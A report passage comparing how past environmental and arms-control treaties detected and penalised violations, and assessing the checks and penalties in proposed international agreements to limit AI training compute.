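The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 worried that factories making ozone-depleting chemicals would move to countries that stayed out, so they used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. From 1990 members could not buy these chemicals from non-members, and later they could not sell to them either. Hovi and Skodvin trace the restrictions largely to an American proposal. The United States already regulated CFCs, so it had to change little to comply, and American companies wanted to sell the substitutes. The evidence that the restrictions worked is anecdotal, but some countries seem to have joined after realising they would otherwise lose Western markets.

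Since 1991, richer countries have also paid into a fund that helps poorer ones convert their factories. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at first, but every country has since joined. Because the threat and the money arrived at almost the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed.

In 1995, Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. They restricted its CFC exports and made foreign aid for its factories depend on progress. Russia objected but could not veto the decision, and it closed its last CFC plants in 2000. This is the closest an environmental treaty has come to penalizing a great power, although the other members had unusual leverage because Russia was then poor and wanted the aid.

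A more famous breach began around 2012. Members had agreed to end production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. Emissions were roughly 13,000 tonnes a year higher than expected. Campaigners then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical because it was cheap. In 2019 an international team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China.

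The other members asked China for information but imposed no penalty. Chinese law already banned the chemical, and the government sent inspectors to foam factories and closed some illegal producers. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level, and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in one year.

This case supports the management school's view, since publicity and a domestic crackdown were enough to stop the production. But the culprits appear to have been small companies that Beijing had little reason to protect. A government that had ordered the production itself would have been harder to embarrass into stopping. The emissions had also been rising for about five years before anyone published the evidence, and a delay that long would be far too slow to catch an AI training run that takes months.

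### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

Kyoto's penalty for excess emissions in 2008–2012, the shortfall plus 30%, came out of a country's allowance for the next period. Canada had promised to keep its emissions 6% below their 1990 level, or about 560 million tonnes a year, and actually emitted about 700 million. Its debt would have been roughly

(700 − 560) × 5 years × 1.3 = 910 million tonnes

which is more than a year and a half of its allowance.

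Canada never faced the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing its emissions target. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw, and said meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The treaty required a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the five-year commitment period ended. The penalty could not have applied until experts had reviewed the final emissions figures, which took several more years.

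Canada might not have lost much by staying in the treaty either. The repayment would have come out of a future target that Canada still had to negotiate, and it could have held out for a generous one. It could also have declined a target altogether, as Japan and Russia did for the second period while remaining in the treaty. Penalties like this are a weak threat because they take effect only if the violator agrees to a new commitment.

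Kyoto's compliance committee did use a different penalty successfully. In April 2008 it found that Greece's system for measuring emissions didn't meet the rules and suspended the country from emissions trading. Greece improved the system and regained its trading rights that November. The suspension had an immediate effect, fixing the system cost little, and it would have made no sense for Greece to leave the treaty over it.

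The United States pressed for strict enforcement while the rules were under negotiation, then never ratified the treaty. Hovi and Skodvin attribute this pressure to the American expectation that domestic courts would make the United States comply anyway, so penalties would mostly affect other countries.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no penalties, and its compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Governments choose their own targets, and missing one breaks no binding rule. *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* (Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl, 2025) says this is because many states regard strong accountability as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and have made an exception mainly for trade.

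Negotiators sometimes leave penalties out of a treaty to attract reluctant major powers. They did so in the Paris Agreement, but the United States still withdrew twice. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, again after a year's notice. The American government had no penalty to escape, so its objection was to the commitment itself.

### Nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies on a longer chain of decisions. Members declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check it. If they find a problem, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the country to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency supplies information and leaves sanctions or military action to the Council. None of these steps is automatic, and any of the Council's five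 permanent members can veto sanctions or military action.

Detection has improved with experience. Early inspections focused on sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments agreed to stronger inspections that also look for undeclared sites, often with tips from intelligence agencies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the strongest system, though it has faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

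Early detection did not stop North Korea. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. Their samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported the case to the UN Security Council in 1993. China opposed sanctions, and the Council called for cooperation without imposing any.

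Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day because it had used up the rest in 1993.

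The UN Security Council imposed its first major sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test and about fourteen years after inspectors noticed the missing plutonium. By then the sanctions had to make North Korea give up a weapon, which is much harder than deterring a country from building one. The sanctions have since become severe on paper, but in March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

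Iran's case moved faster. An exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors confirmed that it had broken the rules, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions from late 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Iran had no veto on the Council, and other countries could restrict its oil exports and freeze its bank accounts.

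The negotiators also ensured that no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions. If any participant in the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, which would let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Governments can therefore write a penalty that a violator's allies on the Council cannot legally block, if those allies accept the procedure in advance.

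The penalty still failed to restore the deal, which had begun to break down in 2018. The United States left that year and reimposed its own sanctions, even though IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran then began to exceed the limits. A state has little reason to comply if it expects punishment either way, so a deal also needs a promise to stop punishing a state that complies, which a penalty clause can't provide.

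Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has had no access to the key sites since, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more strikes. In June 2026 the agency's board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Iran says routine inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by its state broadcaster, Press TV.

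EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA can no longer establish where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is or how much remains. The agency's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. That amount would be enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment.

Iran has suffered more for its nuclear work than any other member of the treaty, and the attacks probably set its programme back. But they also deprived other governments of most of the information inspectors had been providing. Iran was bombed before it had a weapon, and no country has attacked North Korea since it got one, so a government considering a secret programme might conclude that it should finish quickly, even though the penalties were meant to discourage such programmes.

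### Syria's protector

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three levels of penalty. Its members, acting through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can suspend a violator's privileges, such as its vote. They can also recommend that governments impose sanctions. They can refer the most serious cases to the UN Security Council, which alone can make sanctions compulsory or authorise force. Hovi and Skodvin argue that the Council's role made the convention easier for the United States to support, since it could veto the harshest measures against itself.

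The United States broke the Chemical Weapons Convention by missing the final 2012 deadline for destroying its stockpile. It finished only in 2023. Russia was also late. The other members asked both countries for extra reports but penalized neither. This leniency was reasonable because the delays came from the difficulty of destroying old weapons safely, but it leaves no precedent for punishing a major power.

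In a different kind of breach, Syria's army fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, killing hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan that Russia and the United States had worked out, and by the middle of 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force achieved more in a year than persuasion had in the previous two decades. The Security Council also warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke its new promises.

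Syria broke its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention by keeping part of its stockpile and dropping chlorine on towns held by rebels. In 2016 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible for several attacks. Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution to impose sanctions in February 2017. Sarin killed scores of people in Khan Shaykhun that April, and the team again blamed the government. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended the investigation and the prospect of a penalty.

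Other governments acted on their own. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, but a year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France. The OPCW's members also gave the organisation the power to name those responsible, which needed a majority vote but not the Council's permission. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the strongest penalty they could impose themselves. The suspension came almost eight years after the first sarin attack, and Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

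Every member of the Security Council had the same reports, and the veto's main effect was to stop them from acting on those reports together. A violator without its own veto can still be protected by a permanent member that values their alliance more than the treaty.

### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

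The Soviet government had started to expand its programme at about the time it signed, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a civilian drug company that served as cover. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this and asked questions in public, but they could not demand access to the site, and they made no formal complaint to the Council.

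The proof came from people, including Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme in detail. The British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders in private because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cooperation they needed on larger matters such as German reunification. In 1992 the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued and ordered it to stop, but nobody imposed a penalty.

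Wasil and colleagues conclude that such a treaty needs verification. The history supports this, but two governments with good evidence chose to keep quiet about it, so inspectors alone might not have changed the outcome. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its drug companies' commercial secrets. AI developers would raise a similar objection.

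### New START, where the only penalty was to do the same

The strategic arms treaties between the United States and Russia do not provide for fines or a court. If one side cheats, the other can do the same or withdraw. The last of them, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, either could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

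By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) follows what happened next:

- In March 2020 both countries paused inspections because of the pandemic.
- In August 2022, six months into the invasion of Ukraine, the United States asked to resume. Russia exempted all its sites the next day, and complained that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out.
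- In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach. Russia suspended its participation in February but promised to keep to the limits.
- In March the United States withheld its twice-yearly data. In June it stopped its daily notifications too.

American officials called their steps proportionate and reversible and said they wanted Russia to return to compliance, but it did not. Putin had tied the suspension to American support for Ukraine, and losing data on missiles was trivial by comparison.

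Matching may have done more to protect the limits themselves. Each side had spare warheads that it could load onto existing missiles, so each knew that the other could answer an increase. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the U.S. State Department could not certify that Russia was complying, because Russia had stopped sending the information. Still, the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the department suspected only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. It may be that neither government wanted more warheads in those years, and the record doesn't show whether this or fear of a response held them back.

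States don't always carry out their threats to leave a treaty, either. When the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty, it said that an American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty on missile defences would be a reason to leave START. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002, but Russia stayed in START and negotiated another agreement with the Americans that year, presumably because the limits still served its interests.

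New START could be extended only once, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, but on the day it expired Donald Trump rejected the offer in a social media post and called for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START*, 2026). A week later the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiations for the treaty, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead if both sides began to load extra warheads.

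That had not visibly happened by July. In *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report, Russia's envoy in Geneva acknowledged that Washington was not yet speaking of an increase, but said it was prepared to use its reserve capacity. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports Putin's remark that their declaration would not force countries to comply. There were still no negotiations on a successor in December, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). For the first time in decades, the two largest nuclear arsenals face no legal limits or inspections, and any restraint that remains depends on each side expecting the other to match it.

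### Which penalties arrived?

The cases differ in how the violator could avoid a penalty.

| Violator | Who could impose the penalty | Way out for the violator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (ozone, 1995) | Other members | None | Export limits, conditional aid |
| Greece (Kyoto) | Compliance committee | None worth using | Seven months without emissions trading |
| Canada (Kyoto) | Compliance committee | Withdrawal | None |
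| North Korea (NPT) | Security Council | Withdrawal, Chinese opposition | UN sanctions after its first test |
| Iran (NPT and 2015 deal) | Security Council, then snapback | None in 2006 or 2025 | UN sanctions, twice |
| Syria (chemical weapons) | Security Council, OPCW members | Russian veto | Loss of vote in 2021 |
| Soviet Union (biological weapons) | Security Council | Its own veto | None |
| Russia (New START) | United States | None | Matching suspension |

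Deterrence had already failed in all of these cases, so they make penalties look weaker than they are. The list doesn't include governments that considered cheating and decided against it. The statistical estimates that NPT members are much less likely to pursue nuclear weapons suggest that there may have been several such governments.

The list is more useful for comparing designs. A committee or a majority of members could impose some penalties without the Security Council, but not always quickly. Russia in 1995 and Greece in 2008 faced penalties within months, while Syria kept its vote for almost eight years after the first sarin attack. Penalties worked best when they took away a current benefit of membership that the violator could regain by complying, as Greece did. Snapback, the only automatic route to UN sanctions, took a month, while sanctions on North Korea took about fourteen years.

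A government can escape a treaty's penalty by withdrawing before the penalty takes effect. Canada had to give a year's notice to leave the Kyoto Protocol, but the penalty was several years away. North Korea had to give only three months' notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators could require longer notice, or keep a violator liable after it leaves for breaches it committed as a member. Neither change would stop a government that was willing to withdraw illegally, but that government could no longer claim it had followed the rules.

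Major powers have mostly avoided penalties for breaking treaties, though Russia accepted export limits on CFCs when it needed foreign money. In the weapons cases, no treaty body penalized the Soviet Union, Russia, China or the United States. The only response that affected any of them was a rival stopping what the violator had already stopped doing. Russia lost some information about American missiles as a result, but was content to do without it.

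## What checks and penalties do proposed AI agreements contain?

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. One binding treaty on AI is open for signature, but it deals with human rights and barely regulates training. The United States and China have started talks on AI safety but have not announced any limits. The proposals that would impose limits come from researchers, and they are far more precise about how to detect a violation than about the consequences.

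### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened a convention on AI for signature. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty in the field.

Governments that join the AI treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024) must make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must require suitable transparency about AI-generated content and make somebody accountable when an AI system does harm. These duties apply in full to public bodies and to companies working for them. Each government decides how to deal with other companies.

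The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. Developers train a model before releasing it, so training would normally fall outside the convention even if every country joined.

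The convention relies mostly on transparency. Parties report to one another on their actions, set up national oversight bodies, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention sets no penalty for a government that ignores its duties. In the 2022 meta-analysis, it would have belonged with the human rights treaties, which had no measurable effect on average.

The Council of Europe's AI convention isn't in force either. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, and only the European Union had ratified. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU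 is not a member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

The treaty's supporters could reply that it is only a framework, which later agreements can supplement. The Montreal Protocol, for example, added binding limits to a 1985 convention on the ozone layer that had none. But a protocol on training runs would have to remove the treaty's exemptions for defence and unreleased systems, which governments presumably wanted.

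### American and Chinese talks

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence but did not go into its definition. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise covers only military use and would not stop anyone from training a larger model. Neither meeting is known to have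 produced a limit on training or a right to inspect a data centre.

Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Their dispute over AI chips and export controls also continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

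Governments can still set up a communication channel before they agree on a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the partial test ban. But by then they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for years, whereas no public negotiation over limits on AI training has begun.

### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

The most complete draft of such a treaty has fifteen articles, with a commentary on nearly all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. It has three levels:

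- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first disclose its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

Existing models have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, because many have public copies that nobody could recall.

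The ban is very strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the limit, and Grok 4 about 500 times. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody can tell before training a larger model what it will be able to do. They also propose that developers total their operations both in the number format they used and converted to a standard 16-bit format, then report the higher figure.

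The draft would also require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working in a fast number format would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and list every cluster above the threshold. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

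Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP could in four years match a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than GPT-5 used. The proposed treaty would therefore prohibit research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in their organisations. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately, although either the United States or China could reverse the change after thirty days.

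The research ban may be the hardest part to accept. It would extend inspection from machines to people, including the technical staff at the leading AI companies, whom Scher and colleagues estimate at roughly 5,000. They admit governments could abuse such powers, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power much more.

### What would happen to a violator

Under this draft, a member that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the case can go to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it may order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

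This would probably count as an enforcement mechanism under Poirier's definition, since a committee can impose a specific consequence. Making a government surrender chips is a sensible penalty because it removes the means to repeat the breach. The clause on sanctions is much vaguer. It doesn't specify their size or length, or require anyone to impose them.

A larger weakness is that the draft, read literally, would let the United States and China each block a finding against itself. The Council acts by consensus, and the draft has no rule requiring an accused member to abstain.

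Surprise inspections of suspected sites have the same problem: they also need the Council's consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Their version looks stronger against other countries, because neither Council member would have much reason to protect a third country's secret project unless that country was an ally, as Syria was of Russia.

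The veto does not apply to Protective Actions, which any member may take alone if there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. The member should normally try sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans first. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must name its targets publicly and stop once the threat is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but again by consensus, so either Council member could block criticism of its own attack.

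Scher and colleagues state all this explicitly because they think clear rules deter better than implied threats. That is reasonable for a small country with a secret data centre. But for the United States and China, the draft offers little between a complaint and unilateral action, much like New START. Taking away the accused member's vote would not help, because it would leave the accuser as the only judge in a council of two.

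### Higher limits on training

Three other proposals have higher limits:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a "pause button" for large training runs.
- *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, bans runs above 10^27 FLOP and would license smaller ones.
- *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, has the same two limits.

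Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in eight proposals and sorted the proposals' technical measures into 34 kinds, from cameras to export controls. The table also shows roughly how many H100s would reach each ban's compute threshold in a year if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year | Kinds of technical measure |
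|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 80 | 26 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 800 | 10 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 80,000 | 10 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 80,000 | 8 |

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The loosest, 10^27 FLOP, would have allowed every training run for which this report has given figures, including Grok 4. But if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of that year, and even this limit would constrain the leading developers today.

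A low limit covers more models that might be dangerous but is easier to break in secret, because 80 chips are much easier to hide than 80,000. That may be why the draft with the lowest limit has by far the most checks. *A Narrow Path* also caps processing speed, at the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre caps it at that of about 100,000.

The proposals use different methods to check compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose inspectors, cameras and chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed. Aguirre relies more on cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and on switches that can disable chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither proposal includes a way to find hidden chips, such as satellites or protection for whistleblowers. *A Narrow Path* includes satellites, aircraft and monitoring of electricity use.

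*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews further proposals, which would begin regulating training at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some would let only a joint international laboratory train larger models. Under Tolga Bilge's proposal, only the laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A joint laboratory would also give members a reason to comply, because the others could exclude a violator from the shared work.

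### A treaty without a fixed ban

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. These institutes are mostly government bodies that test AI models. By early 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such an institute or a similar body.

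A treaty that lets an institute pause models it considers too dangerous would regulate danger more directly than a FLOP limit does, but a breach would be harder to prove. An inspector only has to establish how much compute a training run used to show that it broke a 10^24 FLOP limit. The institute would have to argue that the model is too dangerous, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can't certify a model as safe. Small changes to the wording of a test question can noticeably change the result.

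The treaty would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti, one researcher in the review, expects that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. Their rule would be much easier to enforce, because a developer without good evidence would have to wait.

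A pause order is not a penalty in the sense used by the treaty studies, because it could apply to a developer that had broken no rule. If a government told its developer to ignore the order, the other members would need a further response. Similarly, licences and chip-disabling switches act on companies and machines, and restrain a government only if it can't override them.

### Many checks, few penalties

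The table compares the institutions in the three agreements, using the four mechanisms from the treaty studies.

| | Council of Europe convention | Scher and colleagues | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 21 signatories, one ratification | United States and China, then others | Countries in a network of safety institutes |
| Who checks | National bodies | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, spy agencies | The safety institutes |
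| Penalty for a government | None | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force | None, but development can be paused |
| Who decides | Nobody | The Council, or one state acting alone | The safety institutes |
| Main mechanisms | Transparency | All four | Oversight |

For the other three proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list mostly transparency measures, such as chip registers, and oversight measures, such as inspections and approval before training. They did not set out to record penalties for governments.

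In Scher and colleagues' draft, six of the fifteen articles deal mainly with checking. They cover where chips are, how factories make them, what they are being used for, what researchers are working on, how to investigate suspicions, and what finished models can do. Many of the provisions are exact. For example, members must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and open a suspected site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year. The list of penalties available to the Council is four short lines long and contains no numbers. The draft doesn't require the Council to decide by a certain date or to impose any penalty.

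It is understandable that proposals specify checks more carefully than penalties, because engineers can develop better checks without waiting for politicians, and a real negotiation would settle many details later. But detection deters little unless a response is likely, so drafters have good reason to write the penalties as carefully as the checks.

Under the penalty that Kyoto's negotiators wrote, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall plus 30%. An AI agreement could use a similar formula. A government that allowed an illegal training run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about a month using 10,000 H100s, might have to hand over that number of H100-equivalents plus 30%, or 13,000, within 30 days. Negotiators could argue about the numbers, but everyone would know the penalty for a breach in advance.

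### Two countries or all of them?

The meta-analysis's result on small forums seems to favour starting with the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, although the study did not cover bilateral treaties. Trump's rejection of global rules also makes a universal treaty unlikely for now.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft agreement would therefore attract other countries by reserving AI chips for members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

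A universal treaty negotiated through the United Nations would have a better claim to bind all countries. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an American or Chinese inspector could refuse permission for a training run in France, and the Council could amend the treaty for all members without asking them. Many governments would resent this. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, partly because it gives five countries rights it denies to the rest.

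A larger membership would also help if one of the two big powers were accused of a violation, because a council of only those two would have nobody to break a tie. The members of the Montreal Protocol restricted Russia's exports over its objections, and the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention outvoted Syria and its allies.

One drawback of a universal treaty is slow ratification. The Council of Europe convention, which requires far less of governments, had one ratification after two years. Another is that Taiwan, whose factories make almost all advanced chips, is not a member of the United Nations. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA even though it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

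A small group of governments that includes those of the chip suppliers is probably the best place to start. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two of the three makers of the fast memory those chips use are South Korean, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. The group would have four governments, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States and China, with a separate arrangement for Taiwan. That is within the range where Poirier said treaties seemed to do well. Others could join later, as more than 100 countries did after three governments negotiated the partial test ban.

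The Netherlands and South Korea could then vote when the United States and China accused each other. Both are American allies, though, so China would probably insist on adding a country it trusted more.

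## Could hidden AI chips be found as missiles and emissions can be?

Governments can punish a training run that violates a treaty only if someone has found it, no matter how many of them vote on violations. Inspectors have faced the same problem with missiles, nuclear material and pollution, some of which have been much easier to find than others.

| | Long-range missiles | Fissile material | Greenhouse gases | AI chips |
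|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Missiles, launchers, warheads | Kilograms of plutonium and enriched uranium | Tonnes emitted | Chips, and the FLOP they perform |
| What is visible from outside | Silos, submarines and bomber bases, but not the warheads | Reactors, but often not enrichment plants | The gases themselves, in the air | Power and cooling equipment at large sites |
| Civilian uses | Few, mainly space launches | Electricity, medicine, research | Most of the economy | Nearly all current use |
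| Producers | Fewer than ten countries | More than a dozen countries | Every country | One company makes most advanced chips |
| How fast the forbidden quantity changes | Not at all under New START, which kept a limit of 1,550 warheads | Hardly at all: the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb | Targets tighten over decades | The computation needed for a given ability falls severalfold a year |

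Missiles were the easiest to count because, by the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's silos by satellite without permission, and missile silos have no civilian use. Greenhouse gases come from almost everywhere, but they spread across borders, which is how air samples taken in South Korea and Japan revealed illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China. A training run gives off only heat, as all computing does, so anyone looking for a secret run has to find the chips.

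The closest comparison to AI chips is fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. It also has many legitimate uses, small amounts of it matter, and a secret plant can look like an ordinary building. Inspectors would have a large advantage with chips, because far fewer factories can make them than can enrich uranium. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is about the same as it was decades ago.

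### Few factories can make the chips

An advanced AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, and chipmakers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, on machines that only ASML sells, and controls essentially all of the packaging, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

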